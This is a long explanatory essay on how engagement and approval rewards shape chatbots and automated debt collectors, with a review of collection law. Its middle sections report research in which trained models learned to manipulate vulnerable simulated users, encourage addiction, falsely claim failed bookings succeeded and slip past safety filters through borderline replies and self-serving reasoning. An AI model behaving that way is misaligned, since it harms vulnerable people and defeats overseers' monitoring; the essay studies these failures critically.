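The streaming service might test two versions of its cancellation page every month and keep the one with fewer cancellations. One month the winner has a smaller link, and another month it has an extra question about the reason for leaving. If each winner reduces cancellations by 5%, they are down 46% after a year, even if no one proposed trapping customers. The people who approved each change may have seen a slightly tidier page and a drop in cancellations, without knowing that the drop included the subscriber who gave up when the bus arrived.

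Chatbots can go through the same process one reply at a time. In 2023 the company behind Chai published an unusually open account of how it did this. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a model to predict which replies keep people talking. In its simplest form, the method had three steps:

1. Take past conversations and label each reply 1 if the user wrote again and 0 if it was the last message.
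2. Train a small model to predict that label.
3. When a user writes, have the chatbot draft four replies, and send the one with the highest predicted score.

Under this labeling scheme, if the chatbot answers a goodbye with "Take care!" and the user leaves, the reply gets a 0. If it answers with a hook such as "Before you go..." and the user asks what it is, the reply gets a 1. The labels therefore train the scoring model to rate hooks higher, even though nobody has written a rule about farewells. If one draft in ten contained a hook and the scoring model always rated hooks highest, picking the best of four drafts would produce a hook 34% of the time, more than triple the original rate, without any change to the chatbot that writes the drafts. With 16 drafts, a number that Irvine and colleagues also tried, the rate would be 81%.

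In their month-long test, they compared labels and found that longer conversations and loyal users are different things:

| The scoring model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep writing | +24% | +12% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +4% | +25% |
| Do both | +17% | +30% |

Rewarding the chatbot for keeping the conversation going produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Using a label for whether people were satisfied with a reply brought them back more effectively. This is encouraging because a company could stop rewarding hooks that keep people talking without giving up most of its retention. But combining the labels worked best, so a company that cares only about retention would probably keep some reward for continuing the conversation.

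Meta has since published two accounts of its own. In one, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chat model to earn "love" reactions, the heart users can attach to a reply. In a live test, the version with the strongest training got 28% more of them. But people often use the heart to end a conversation warmly, and a model trained too hard on it began adding lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" to its replies. By contrast, a reward for continued writing penalizes any goodbye after which the user leaves. The choice of reward can therefore affect how a chatbot responds when someone leaves, even if that choice had nothing to do with leaving.

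Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) give the larger and more recent account in *CharacterFlywheel*. They developed 15 successive versions of chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of increasing engagement. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long randomized tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much users interacted with them.

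Nie and colleagues built models to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but decided not to train the chatbot directly on those predictions. Users tend to give a thumbs-up near the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a chatbot rewarded for it could learn to flatter them. The researchers used the predictions only to help choose training examples, and the main reward came from paid annotators who compared replies.

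This removes the most direct way for the model to learn to keep users from leaving, but a slower way remains. Annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the live tests judged new versions by how much people used them, so a version that was slightly better at delaying goodbyes would look like an improvement. The main response metrics that Nie and colleagues list include emojis, preachy tone and needless refusals. They don't include how the model answers a farewell, which would be easy to add.

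None of this proves that engagement training caused the manipulative replies to goodbyes on companion apps. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies came from such training, developers' instructions or something else. Chai, the company known to have rewarded continued conversation, had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that had any, although its system may have changed between 2023 and the audit. The replies may also have come from fiction in the training data. Irvine and colleagues trained their chatbot on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland, and characters in novels sometimes grab people by the arm to stop them from leaving. A company could test whether engagement training is responsible by sending the same goodbyes to its model before and after that training.

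### Useful offers and obstruction

Subscription companies can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that a *save offer*, made to someone about to cancel, can be worth having. A customer who finds the service too expensive may be happy to pay half, and one who is going abroad may not know they can pause the subscription. A rule against any message after a customer says "cancel" would remove these options, and people with little money might miss the discount most.

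Strahilevitz recommends a symmetry principle that would allow such offers. It draws on a 2021 FTC statement that cancelling should be at least as easy as signing up. One clear offer beside an equally visible cancel button would probably pass, but a six-screen cancellation process would not if signing up took one screen. The principle also covers nagging, so a company that keeps asking departing customers to stay would have to ask its other customers just as often whether they want to leave.

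An outsider can easily check whether leaving a service takes no more steps than joining it, but counting steps misses the most effective farewell in the companion experiment. That farewell hinted at one more thing without adding any steps, and the button to end the conversation remained available throughout.

A company could settle the question for its own offers with an experiment that randomly divides people who tap "cancel" into three groups. The first group's subscriptions would end immediately, the second would see a single offer that is easy to refuse, and the third would see the company's usual sequence of screens. A month later, everyone still subscribed would get a message that let them cancel with one tap and get their last payment back.

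Suppose that of the 1,000 people in each group, 200 stay after the single offer and 300 stay after the usual sequence. The usual sequence looks better on the company's dashboard. But if 20 people in the single-offer group and 170 in the other group then take the refund, the single offer has kept 180 people who want to be there and the usual sequence only 130. Some satisfied customers will take the refund for the money, but that should happen in both groups. Immediate cancellations are also informative, because many of those people would come back within the month if they had wanted a better deal. The company should also look separately at customers with failed payments or other signs of money trouble, because an offer that is useful on average can still trap them.

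In the experiment that varied the length of the chat, the companion chatbot's hint raised people's curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but had no detectable effect on how much they expected to enjoy staying.

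## Simulations in which an agent is trained on payment or approval

Training a chatbot on real people with gambling problems until it learns what they respond to would be unethical, but researchers can run that experiment on simulated people, usually played by language models. Because the researchers write these characters, they also know who is vulnerable, which neither debt collectors' records nor the audit of companion apps could show.

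### Training a chatbot on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model to get good ratings from simulated users. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and almost always behaved well at first. The researchers then repeated five steps:

1. Have the current model talk to a batch of simulated users, each with a written problem.
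2. Ask a second language model to take each user's point of view and rate the replies from 1 to 10.
3. Count the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. In a batch of 160, that is ten of each.
4. Adjust the model so that replies like the thumbs-up ones become more likely and replies like the thumbs-down ones less likely.
5. Start again with the adjusted model, until the ratings stop rising.

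Step 4 uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which suits this data because it can learn from single replies, while many other methods need two replies to the same message. No step rewards manipulation as such, but if a slightly more indulgent reply earns a high rating, the next version of the model gives such replies a little more often, and the next batch contains more of them.

| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the model learned to do |
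| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style chat | A wish to continue a habit such as gambling, overspending or drug use | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | A request for a ticket or table, which the booking tool fails to process | Claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Doubts about whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | A political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

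The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy more cards. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her on how to avoid being noticed.

In this first experiment, every user rewarded bad behavior, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings are unrealistic. In the advice setting, for instance, users who made the harmful choice then had a good experience. The booking result depends on the fewest assumptions about people, since anyone might give a booking a good rating before learning that it failed.

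### Finding the 2%

Many people who talk to a chatbot about a gambling habit would prefer honest advice to encouragement, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy-chat users into two groups. Gullible users rated encouragement highly, and the others rated good advice highly. The model also received a short note about each user, which described the gullible ones as trusting or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

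Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the same share as in the invented loan portfolio, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating the others appropriately.

Training only on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations may give a small group of users extra influence. In a mixed batch of 160 users, about three would be gullible. If all three gave top ratings to encouragement, they could supply three of the ten thumbs-up conversations.

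The researchers then varied the clues, using a population in which half the users were gullible:

| What distinguished gullible users | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Their favorite color was red, and the others' was blue | The model learned the harmful behavior faster than with notes about character |
| The wording of their first message, with no notes | Again faster |
| Very subtle differences in wording, with no notes | The model struggled after one message but not after two |
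| Nothing at the start, only their later replies | The model behaved harmfully with 75% of gullible users and 20% of the others |

The color result is surprising because a favorite color has nothing to do with being gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that a note calling someone gullible made the safety-trained model respond more cautiously at first, so training took longer to find the harmful replies. If so, deleting a "hardship" field from a collector's records could do some damage by removing a cue for caution.

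The last row also shows that targeting harms people outside the target group. When half the users were gullible, about one in five harmful conversations involved someone who wasn't. Williams and colleagues expect this proportion to depend on how common gullible users are.

### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on one public test for toxic language and two for *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. In one sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions that come with a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. In the other, it gives feedback on poems, arguments and math solutions that the user claims to like or dislike. In the toxicity test, it completes unfinished sentences.

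Test scores often didn't change, even for models trained entirely on gullible users. For the model trained with 2% gullible users, the differences from the original model disappeared. None of these tests includes a person with a gambling problem who trusts the chatbot completely, so they never trigger the behavior. The models' harmful habits carried over to topics they had not trained on, and sometimes to other settings. For example, a model trained to give harmful advice also lied about bookings.

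Even reviewers of real conversations could miss this kind of targeting if they looked only at averages. A model that harmed every gullible user and no one else would have a harm rate of 2%. Reviewers could catch it much more easily by sending the same message twice, once with a note describing a dependent user and once with a note describing an independent one.

### Safeguards that changed the form of the harm

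Continuing safety training alongside the training on ratings did little to reduce the harm in the therapy chats, even when Williams and colleagues drew up to 75% of the training data from two public safety datasets. It did improve the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests. A company that added safety data and relied on those tests would have more confidence in a model that was about as harmful as before.

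The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. These filters often helped, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model learned to raise doubts about the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Many of these conversations passed the filter, even though the filter had access to the failed booking and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception.

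The filter failed differently in the therapy chats. It caught most of the bad conversations, and the rest looked mostly harmless, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline cases that passed. Removing the worst examples is therefore not enough when the ratings still favor borderline replies.

A filter that removed only false threats of a lawsuit could push a debt collector's system toward true but frightening remarks about court.

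### Distorted reasoning

Williams and colleagues next asked a model trained with 10% gullible users to write out its reasoning before each reply, which it had not done during training. Its first explanations were vague, so they instructed it to keep asking itself why it wanted to respond in a particular way.

One test involved a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was tempted to use it again to stay awake at work. When the notes described him as open to other ways of handling stress, the model reasoned about the dangers of a relapse and encouraged him to stay off the drug. When they described him as dependent on the chatbot, it told him to take the drug, reasoning that this would protect his job and "keep him coming back to therapy".

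The model nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. Williams and colleagues call this *RL-induced motivated reasoning* (RL is reinforcement learning). When they asked the model whether recommending drug use is ever excusable, it said no, so asking about its principles would not have exposed the problem. It is unclear how closely the written reasons match the process that produced the replies, which matters to anyone who wants to monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

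Williams and colleagues also found large increases in harmful behavior in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. All of these models date from 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to models in use in 2026. But the incentive to manipulate comes from the ratings, and the researchers expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective.

The researchers had less success training models to plan ahead. Training over as many as ten turns became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than training over one or two. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can learn whom to exploit, but they provide little evidence about strategies that take weeks to carry out.

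### A collector trained on agreement and courtesy

The main goal in debt collection is payment, not approval. *Everyone is unique* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Zhejiang University and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, is a closer match to that setting. The researchers built DebtBench, a set of 11,000 synthetic debtors, and used 10,000 of them to train a collector called DebtGPT.

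A language model derived the debtor profiles from 1,000 real conversations between collectors and debtors. Each profile covers a person's finances, emotions, way of speaking and reason for falling behind. It also includes gaps in legal and financial knowledge, since real debtors sometimes believe, for instance, that they could go to jail for not paying. The profiles have to specify these gaps because language models are otherwise too accurate about the law to make such mistakes.

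In each negotiation, the two sides try to agree on a discount, an upfront payment, a deadline for that payment and a number of monthly installments. To train DebtGPT, the researchers had it draft several possible replies at each turn. A judge model kept the most respectful, clear and feasible ones. The researchers then simulated how the conversation would continue after each of these replies and trained DebtGPT to prefer those that led to the highest reward:

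R = w₁ × agreement quality + w₂ × interaction experience

Agreement quality measures how good the terms are for the creditor. Interaction experience is a language model's rating of the collector's empathy, respect, transparency and communication. The weights, w₁ and w₂, determine how much courtesy the system may give up for better terms, but they don't guarantee a minimum level of courtesy.

Yang, Tang and colleagues tested 16 models on the remaining 1,000 debtors, all played by another language model. These are some of the results:

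| Collector | Reached an agreement | Collection rate | Monthly payments affordable | Satisfaction (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 85.5% | 94.8% | 7.02 |
| DebtGPT | 84.1% | 79.5% | 94.8% | 7.29 |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.2% | 72.3% | 94.0% | 7.11 |
| Qwen3-8B (DebtGPT before training) | 73.2% | 69.4% | 94.5% | 7.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9% | 50.8% | 95.8% | 5.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.5% | 42.4% | 94.7% | 5.65 |

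The collection rate is the share of the debt left after the discount, with failed negotiations counting as zero. It measures what debtors promise to pay. The simulated debtors' tactics include agreeing without intending to pay, and a debtor who does this raises the rate as much as one who pays in full.

### When a concession counts as a failure

The paper's results don't strongly support its claim that most models have low collection rates because they "over-concede", or give debtors better terms than necessary to reach a deal. Dividing the collection rate by the share of negotiations that ended in agreement gives the average share of the debt that remained after the discount. By this measure, DebtGPT discounted debts by an average of 5.4%, slightly more than the 5.2% it gave before training. DeepSeek-R1 gave only 2.2%, and its collection rate was low because almost half of its negotiations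 failed. DebtGPT may have become firmer about other terms, such as upfront payments, but its higher collection rate came from reaching more agreements.

The paper illustrates its argument with Leo, a simulated debtor who is unemployed. The untrained model gave him a 20% discount, a 15% upfront payment and 12 months to pay the rest. DebtGPT gave him no discount and a 20% upfront payment, also with 12 months for the rest. On a debt of 10,000 yuan, before interest, the terms would look like this:

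| | Untrained model | DebtGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Due within two weeks | 1,200 yuan | 2,000 yuan |
| Each month for a year | 567 yuan | 667 yuan |
| Total | 8,000 yuan | 10,000 yuan |

The paper presents DebtGPT's deal as the better one. Lenders have good reasons to train a collector this way, since they can't forgive part of every debt and some people exaggerate their problems. But the collector's instructions allow discounts for people in extreme hardship, and Leo has lost his income. Whether the untrained model was too generous depends on what he can afford. The reward for agreement quality leaves this out, so it affects the training only through the judge's opinion of whether a plan is feasible.

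Averages for different types of debtors are more worrying than this one case:

| Type of debtor | Share of debtors | Reached an agreement | Monthly payments affordable | Satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confrontational | 38% | 52.8% | 97.4% | 6.13 |
| Avoidant | 31% | 65.1% | 95.6% | 6.98 |
| Helpless | 25% | 80.4% | 90.7% | 7.53 |
| Cooperative | 6% | 86.1% | 99.6% | 7.76 |

Helpless debtors agreed often and received high satisfaction scores, yet 9.3% of their agreements required monthly payments they couldn't afford, compared with 2.6% for confrontational debtors. Helpless debtors may have less money, which would make the same terms harder for them to meet, so the difference doesn't prove targeting. But rewarding a collector for good terms and pleasant conversations gives it little incentive to correct the difference.

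### Who judges the debtor's experience

The satisfaction scores came from a language model, DeepSeek-V3, which read each conversation along with the debtor's profile, rather than from debtors themselves. To check these scores, Yang, Tang and colleagues had five people with financial experience score 200 conversations from the debtor's perspective. They report that nearly 73% of the model's scores were within one standard deviation of the human ones. If they mean the standard deviation of the differences between the two, this is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because about 68% of values in any bell-shaped distribution lie within one standard deviation of the average.

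Even perfect agreement would show only that the model rates conversations as finance professionals do. These professionals can recognize a polite explanation, but they don't have to make the payments. Someone who agrees to a plan in a friendly conversation and finds out in the third month that the installments are too high might then think less of that conversation.

The rating also has the weakness that Williams and colleagues exploited, which is that a system trained on a judge's opinion can learn to please the judge. DebtGPT's satisfaction score rose only from 7.17 to 7.29 with training, so there is no sign that this happened on a large scale, but a stronger optimizer might find phrases that the judge rewards and real borrowers dislike.

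### Scoring a debtor's later finances

An earlier benchmark, *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gives more weight to the debtor's interests. It projects each simulated debtor's assets and remaining debt for two years after the negotiation. In one example, a six-month plan pushes the debtor's assets below zero. Plans of 12 and 18 months both keep them healthy, but the 18-month plan repays the lender more slowly.

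They score the lender's result with a recovery index, based on how much money comes back and how soon. A debtor health index covers the number of days the person spends in serious financial difficulty and the stability of their finances. The paper calls its combined index a harmonic mean, a kind of average that is low if either number is low. But the published scores fit a version that gives recovery about 80% of the weight. The last column below shows what equal weights would give:

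| Collector | Recovery | Debtor health | Combined, as published | Combined, equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two finance professionals (average) | 0.870 | 0.736 | 0.840 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.816 | 0.698 | 0.789 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.844 | 0.580 | 0.774 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.764 | 0.767 | 0.764 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o has the second-highest published score of the 14 models, but it would have the second-lowest if the weights were equal. Depending on one number in the formula, a benchmark that measures harm to debtors can therefore still give a higher score to a collector that does more harm.

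Wang and colleagues also conclude that language models concede too much, and they tried to correct this by adding two agents, one to plan the negotiation and one to judge each proposal. For a small Qwen model, the added agents raised recovery from 0.731 to 0.828 but lowered debtor health from 0.793 to 0.525. The published combined score rose from 0.737 to 0.783, but it would have fallen from 0.76 to 0.64 if recovery and debtor health had been weighted equally.

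The two professional human collectors recovered more than any model and left debtors in better health than all but two of the models. Two people are a small sample, but their results suggest that some of the apparent conflict between lender and debtor comes from repayment plans that don't suit the debtor. A collector that gives discounts to people who don't need them and tight deadlines to people who can't meet them does worse for both sides.

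### Choosing the collector's emotions

In *EmoDebt*, Long, Liu and colleagues treat emotion as something for the collector to optimize. They were concerned that debtors can fake distress to derail a negotiation with a language model. Their collector chooses which emotion to express at each turn and adjusts its rule for moving from one emotion to another through *Bayesian optimization*, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide which setting to try next. In simulated negotiations, it succeeded more often and worked more efficiently than collectors that ignored emotion or didn't adapt.

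*EQ-Negotiator* (2025) describes a related system that also estimates the debtor's emotional state during the conversation. It helped a model with 7 billion parameters recover more debt than models over ten times as large. The simulated debtors' tactics included cheating, making threats and "playing the victim".

This is a sensible defense against people who lie to a chatbot. But a person who has lost a job may type the same sentence as one who is pretending. If a simulation contains only pretenders, a collector can learn to hold firm against every account of hardship without losing any reward. A fair test would include both kinds of debtor and penalize the collector for pressing the honest ones. The collector could then learn to ask for evidence, such as a letter from an employer, before deciding how firm to be.

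### Planning six months ahead

The negotiations above end with an agreement, but a collector's decisions can extend over many months. *DECODE* (Prado, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) simulates this longer process with equations instead of conversations. Each month, the system chooses no contact, a text, a WhatsApp message or a phone call, together with one of 21 discounts. Over six months, that allows about 350 billion plans for each borrower.

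In the simulation by Prado and colleagues, a borrower's chance of paying in a given month is 1/(1 + e^(−y)), where y adds up the effects of the contact, the discount, fatigue from earlier contacts, the borrower's traits and a hidden state that changes over time. If y is −3, the chance is 4.7%, and a call that adds 0.5 raises it to 7.6%. Because the researchers know all the equations, they can calculate the best possible result and express every system's score as a percentage of it.

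They compared systems that planned one month ahead with otherwise identical ones that planned six months ahead and revised the plan every month. The longer horizon raised one system's score from about 68% to 84% of the optimum and another's from about 66% to 81%. These gains of 15 to 17 points were much larger than the differences between systems with the same horizon, which were below 4 points.

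The simulation shows how a lender could have a strong financial reason to switch from a bandit to a planner. But these gains don't estimate what a real lender would earn by planning ahead, because the researchers deliberately chose a simulated world in which planning matters and gave the systems the correct formulas for contact fatigue and for when a lender gives up on a loan.

The score counts only the lender's expected cash up to the borrower's first payment, minus discounts and the cost of contacts, so what happens to the borrower afterwards doesn't affect it. Contact fatigue lowers the score because borrowers who are tired of being contacted pay less often. If monthly calls still give the highest score, the planner calls every month.

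The experiment therefore can't show whether planning ahead makes a collector gentler or harsher, but a small addition could. One of the hidden traits is *resilience*, so the researchers could count how many calls the least resilient borrowers get under one-month and six-month plans. If the six-month plan gave these borrowers more calls than it gave other borrowers with the same balance and payment history, that would be direct evidence that the planner targets them.

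### What simulated people can establish

Simulations can show that a training method leads an agent to find a weakness if one exists. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to exploit a small group of users despite safety training, and the group was large enough to influence the training. Before that work, a company could have argued that safety training or the group's small size would prevent this. Simulations are also good for testing safeguards, because researchers can compare what a filter catches with what they know is there.

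These simulations can't establish how common the weakness is. Williams and colleagues instructed the model simulating gullible users to reward encouragement, so its high ratings are an assumption of the experiment. A language model playing a debtor is under no financial pressure, and its willingness to accept a payment plan depends on its instructions and on what it has learned about how people behave in such conversations.

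Some evidence from outside the simulations is consistent with their results. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human approval taught models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do very harmful things happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback, including Chai's. This pattern is only suggestive, since most companies don't disclose how they train their systems.

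A lender could make its simulated borrowers more realistic by fitting them to the results of the reminders-only trial suggested earlier. It would also need to vary the signs of vulnerability, so that some borrowers are frightened but polite and others never mention that they have lost a job. If the collector presses these simulated borrowers harder than others, it isn't ready to call real ones. Passing this test is useful, but real borrowers may show signs of vulnerability that the designers didn't think to include.

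## Debt-collection rules as limits on an automated collector

Lawmakers wrote most debt-collection rules with human callers in mind. Because human callers must be paid, an agency that uses them may rarely come near some of the legal limits, while an automated collector can reach them every week. Other rules require judgments that are hard for software, such as whether a borrower has just asked it to stop calling.

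### Who has to follow the US rules

The main federal law is the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA) of 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) spelled out how it applies to phones, texts and email in Regulation F, which took effect in November 2021. Both cover businesses whose main purpose is collecting consumer debts, or that regularly collect debts owed to someone else. They don't cover a company that uses its own name to collect debts owed to it.

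This law therefore does not limit how often the store to which Dana owes $400 can call her, whether it uses people or software. The limits apply once the store hands her account to a collection agency. If the store sells the debt, the limits generally apply only if the buyer's main business is collecting debts, because the Supreme Court held in *Henson v. Santander* (2017) that a company collecting debts it has bought is not collecting for someone else. The act also exempts government employees doing their jobs, so it does not cover New York's tax department.

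The exemption for original creditors matters a lot for AI callers because Salient's customers include large auto lenders. A lender that uses an AI agent to call its own borrowers in its own name is not a debt collector under the FDCPA, though it is less clear whether the vendor could be one. Original creditors still face a federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, and some states go further. California applies most of the FDCPA's rules to them, and Massachusetts limits them to two calls or texts in seven days.

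### Calls, hours and requests to stop

The FDCPA forbids calling people repeatedly "with intent to annoy, abuse, or harass". Intent is hard to apply as a test for software, but Regulation F mostly uses call counts instead. The law presumes that a collector complies if it makes no more than seven calls about a debt in seven consecutive days, and does not call within seven days after a phone conversation about that debt. If the collector breaks either limit, the law presumes a violation. Evidence can overturn both presumptions, so seven calls in one afternoon could still be harassment.

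Unanswered calls and voicemails count toward the limit, but busy signals, texts and emails do not. The limit applies to each debt separately, so a person with three debts at the same agency could get 21 calls in a week. Calls also don't count if the borrower agreed to them within the past seven days. A system that plans ahead would therefore have a reason to end each conversation by asking whether it may call again tomorrow, because a yes removes the week's wait before the next call.

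The Chinese lender's AI callers made almost two calls a day for a year, about twice the US limit. Zoey averages about five attempts per account a week, which would be within that limit.

Collectors must also avoid times and places that they know, or should know, are inconvenient. Unless a borrower has told them otherwise, this rules out contact before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. in the borrower's local time, and it applies to texts and emails as well as calls. A borrower doesn't have to use the word "inconvenient". If Dana says that she works nights and sleeps until 2 p.m., a collector that calls at 10 a.m. has probably broken the rule.

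A borrower can end nearly all communication about the debt by asking the collector in writing to stop, though the collector may still send a few notices, such as a warning that it intends to sue. A spoken request to stop calling ends the calls, but letters can continue. The collector must also explain in every email and text a simple way to opt out of further messages to that address or number. None of this cancels the debt, and the collector may still sue.

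The hard part for software is recognizing the request. The Chinese lender's AI caller had no category for complaints about the calls, so a covered US collector using that software would probably break the law by continuing to call people who had asked it to stop. A modern language model should do much better, but "I can't keep doing this every day" is still ambiguous, and a reward for payments doesn't train the system to treat it as a request to stop.

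### Threats, relatives and disputed debts

The Chinese lender's most effective known tactic, phoning a borrower's parents and colleagues, is almost always illegal for a covered US collector. The collector may contact other people to find out where the borrower is, but usually only once each and without revealing the debt. An AI caller therefore has to confirm who has answered before it mentions the debt.

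The FDCPA also bans threats of violence, obscene language and false statements about the debt. A collector can't threaten an action that it can't legally take or doesn't intend to take. It also can't sue, or threaten to sue, over a debt that is too old for a lawsuit. Courts usually judge a message by how an unsophisticated consumer would understand it. If the collector never sues over debts like Dana's, the remark that some unpaid debts end up in court is therefore risky even though it is literally true.

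People who dispute a debt in writing within 30 days of getting the required notice can halt collection until the collector sends verification. Ben, who argued with the AI caller Eve about a bill he had already settled, might have used that right if he was still within the 30 days. An automated caller that offers only a card payment or a bank transfer does not make that right easy to find.

### Telephone law and enforcement

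The Telephone Consumer Protection Act covers original creditors as well as third-party collectors. It generally requires a person's consent before a company calls their cell phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice, and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The Supreme Court decided in 2025 that trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretations of this law, but many judges will probably agree with this one because "artificial voice" describes a synthetic caller well.

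The FCC treats people who put their cell number on a credit application as having consented to calls about that debt. They can withdraw consent in any reasonable way, and since April 2025 companies have had at most ten business days to comply. Each call that breaks these rules can cost the company $500, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. Under the FDCPA, by contrast, a borrower who sues can recover actual losses and legal fees, plus at most $1,000 more, however many illegal calls the collector made.

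A collector can defend itself under the FDCPA by proving that a violation was unintentional and that it had reasonable procedures to prevent such errors. This defense would be weak for a company that trained its system to maximize the money collected and had no way to check its calls before they were made, even if nobody intended what the system learned to do.

The CFPB, the FTC and borrowers can all enforce the FDCPA. In April 2025 the CFPB told its staff to halve the number of examinations and leave more to the states, though it kept debt collection as a priority. The next month it withdrew 67 guidance documents, including several about debt collection, but did not repeal Regulation F. By July 2026, state attorneys general were increasingly applying existing consumer protection laws to AI, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026). Private lawsuits matter more when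 federal agencies do less, but they depend on borrowers who know their rights and keep a record of the calls.

### British rules about results

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority regulates both lenders and collection agencies. Its consumer credit rules require firms to treat borrowers in difficulty with forbearance, which can mean waiving interest, postponing payments or accepting token amounts for a while. Firms also need policies for the fair treatment of customers they know or reasonably suspect to be vulnerable. The rules set no fixed weekly limit on calls.

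A firm must not press people to pay unreasonably large amounts when this would damage their finances, to pay within an unreasonably short time, or to borrow more to raise the money. The Chinese lender's script, which asked for payment within two hours and suggested borrowing from family, would be hard to defend under these rules. A firm must also suspend collection if someone notifies it that a customer may lack the mental capacity to deal with the debt.

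The *Consumer Duty*, in force since July 2023, also requires firms more generally to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial goals. They must also monitor results, including whether some groups of customers do worse than others. The standard is what a reasonable firm would do, so one bad outcome is not automatically a violation.

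The simulated collector DebtGPT shows what such monitoring might catch. Its negotiations were polite, and each message may have complied with the rules, but helpless debtors agreed to unaffordable monthly payments far more often than confrontational ones did. A UK firm that found this gap among real customers would have to investigate it, whereas Regulation F does not require a US collector to look for it.

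The duty's weakness is that it relies heavily on the firm's judgment and the regulator's attention, because customers can't sue over a breach of the duty itself. They can, however, complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. A review led by the FCA's executive director Sheldon Mills warned of "personalized manipulation" by AI, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026), and Mills said the regulator would need more authority to keep up.

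### Colorado's rules on automated decisions

Colorado regulates the use of technology in decisions about consumers rather than in calls to them. Senate Bill 26-189, which the governor signed in May 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers technology that materially influences a *consequential decision*. RMAI's *Member Alert Colorado Enacts Replacement for Artificial Intelligence Law*, written for companies that buy and collect debts, quotes the definition as including decisions about a consumer's access to "a financial or lending service."

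Colorado's adopted rules expressly include loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) was less clear. It defined financial services as things like loans, accounts and installment plans, without naming collection, but one of its examples was a bank whose system sends a card debt to collections.

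In the draft's example, the bank must tell the customer that the decision was based solely on an automated system and give the main reasons, which are inferences about repayment drawn from the customer's location, credit score and payment history. According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, the adopted rules require such a notice within 30 days. If the person asks for a human review, the company has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish the review, and AI "may not assist" with it.

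A company can refuse the review if it would not be commercially reasonable. The August draft lists seven factors to weigh:

- the type of review required
- how much harm the decision did
- whether it can be reversed
- how useful the available evidence would be
- the company's size and capacity
- the cost and technical feasibility of the review
- whether qualified reviewers are available

The company has to prove its case with specific evidence. If the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need, such as housing, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable.

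Cost is likely to be the strongest argument against reviewing small debts. An hour of a trained reviewer's time is easier to justify for a mortgage than for Dana's $400. But lenders are most likely to leave small debts entirely to software, as the Chinese lender did, so people who never speak to a human collector could also have the weakest claim to a human review.

A review may also miss the problem. In another of the draft's examples, a store's system refuses someone a credit card, and the reviewer only has to confirm that the system worked properly and that the applicant's credit score was too low. An optimizer that has learned to press distressed borrowers is also working properly in that sense, because it does what its reward trained it to do. The draft does call for a fuller review when a system lacked important information or considered the wrong factors, so a borrower who can show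 that the system ignored a hardship has a better chance.

Most of an automated collector's daily work probably falls outside these rules. Sending an account to collections is covered, and refusing a payment plan may be, but the timing and tone of a call don't obviously change anyone's access to a service. IRMI's *Colorado Automated Decision Making Law Definitions and Developer Obligations* explains that a chatbot that only answers questions can also fall outside the law if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and it has a suitable usage policy.

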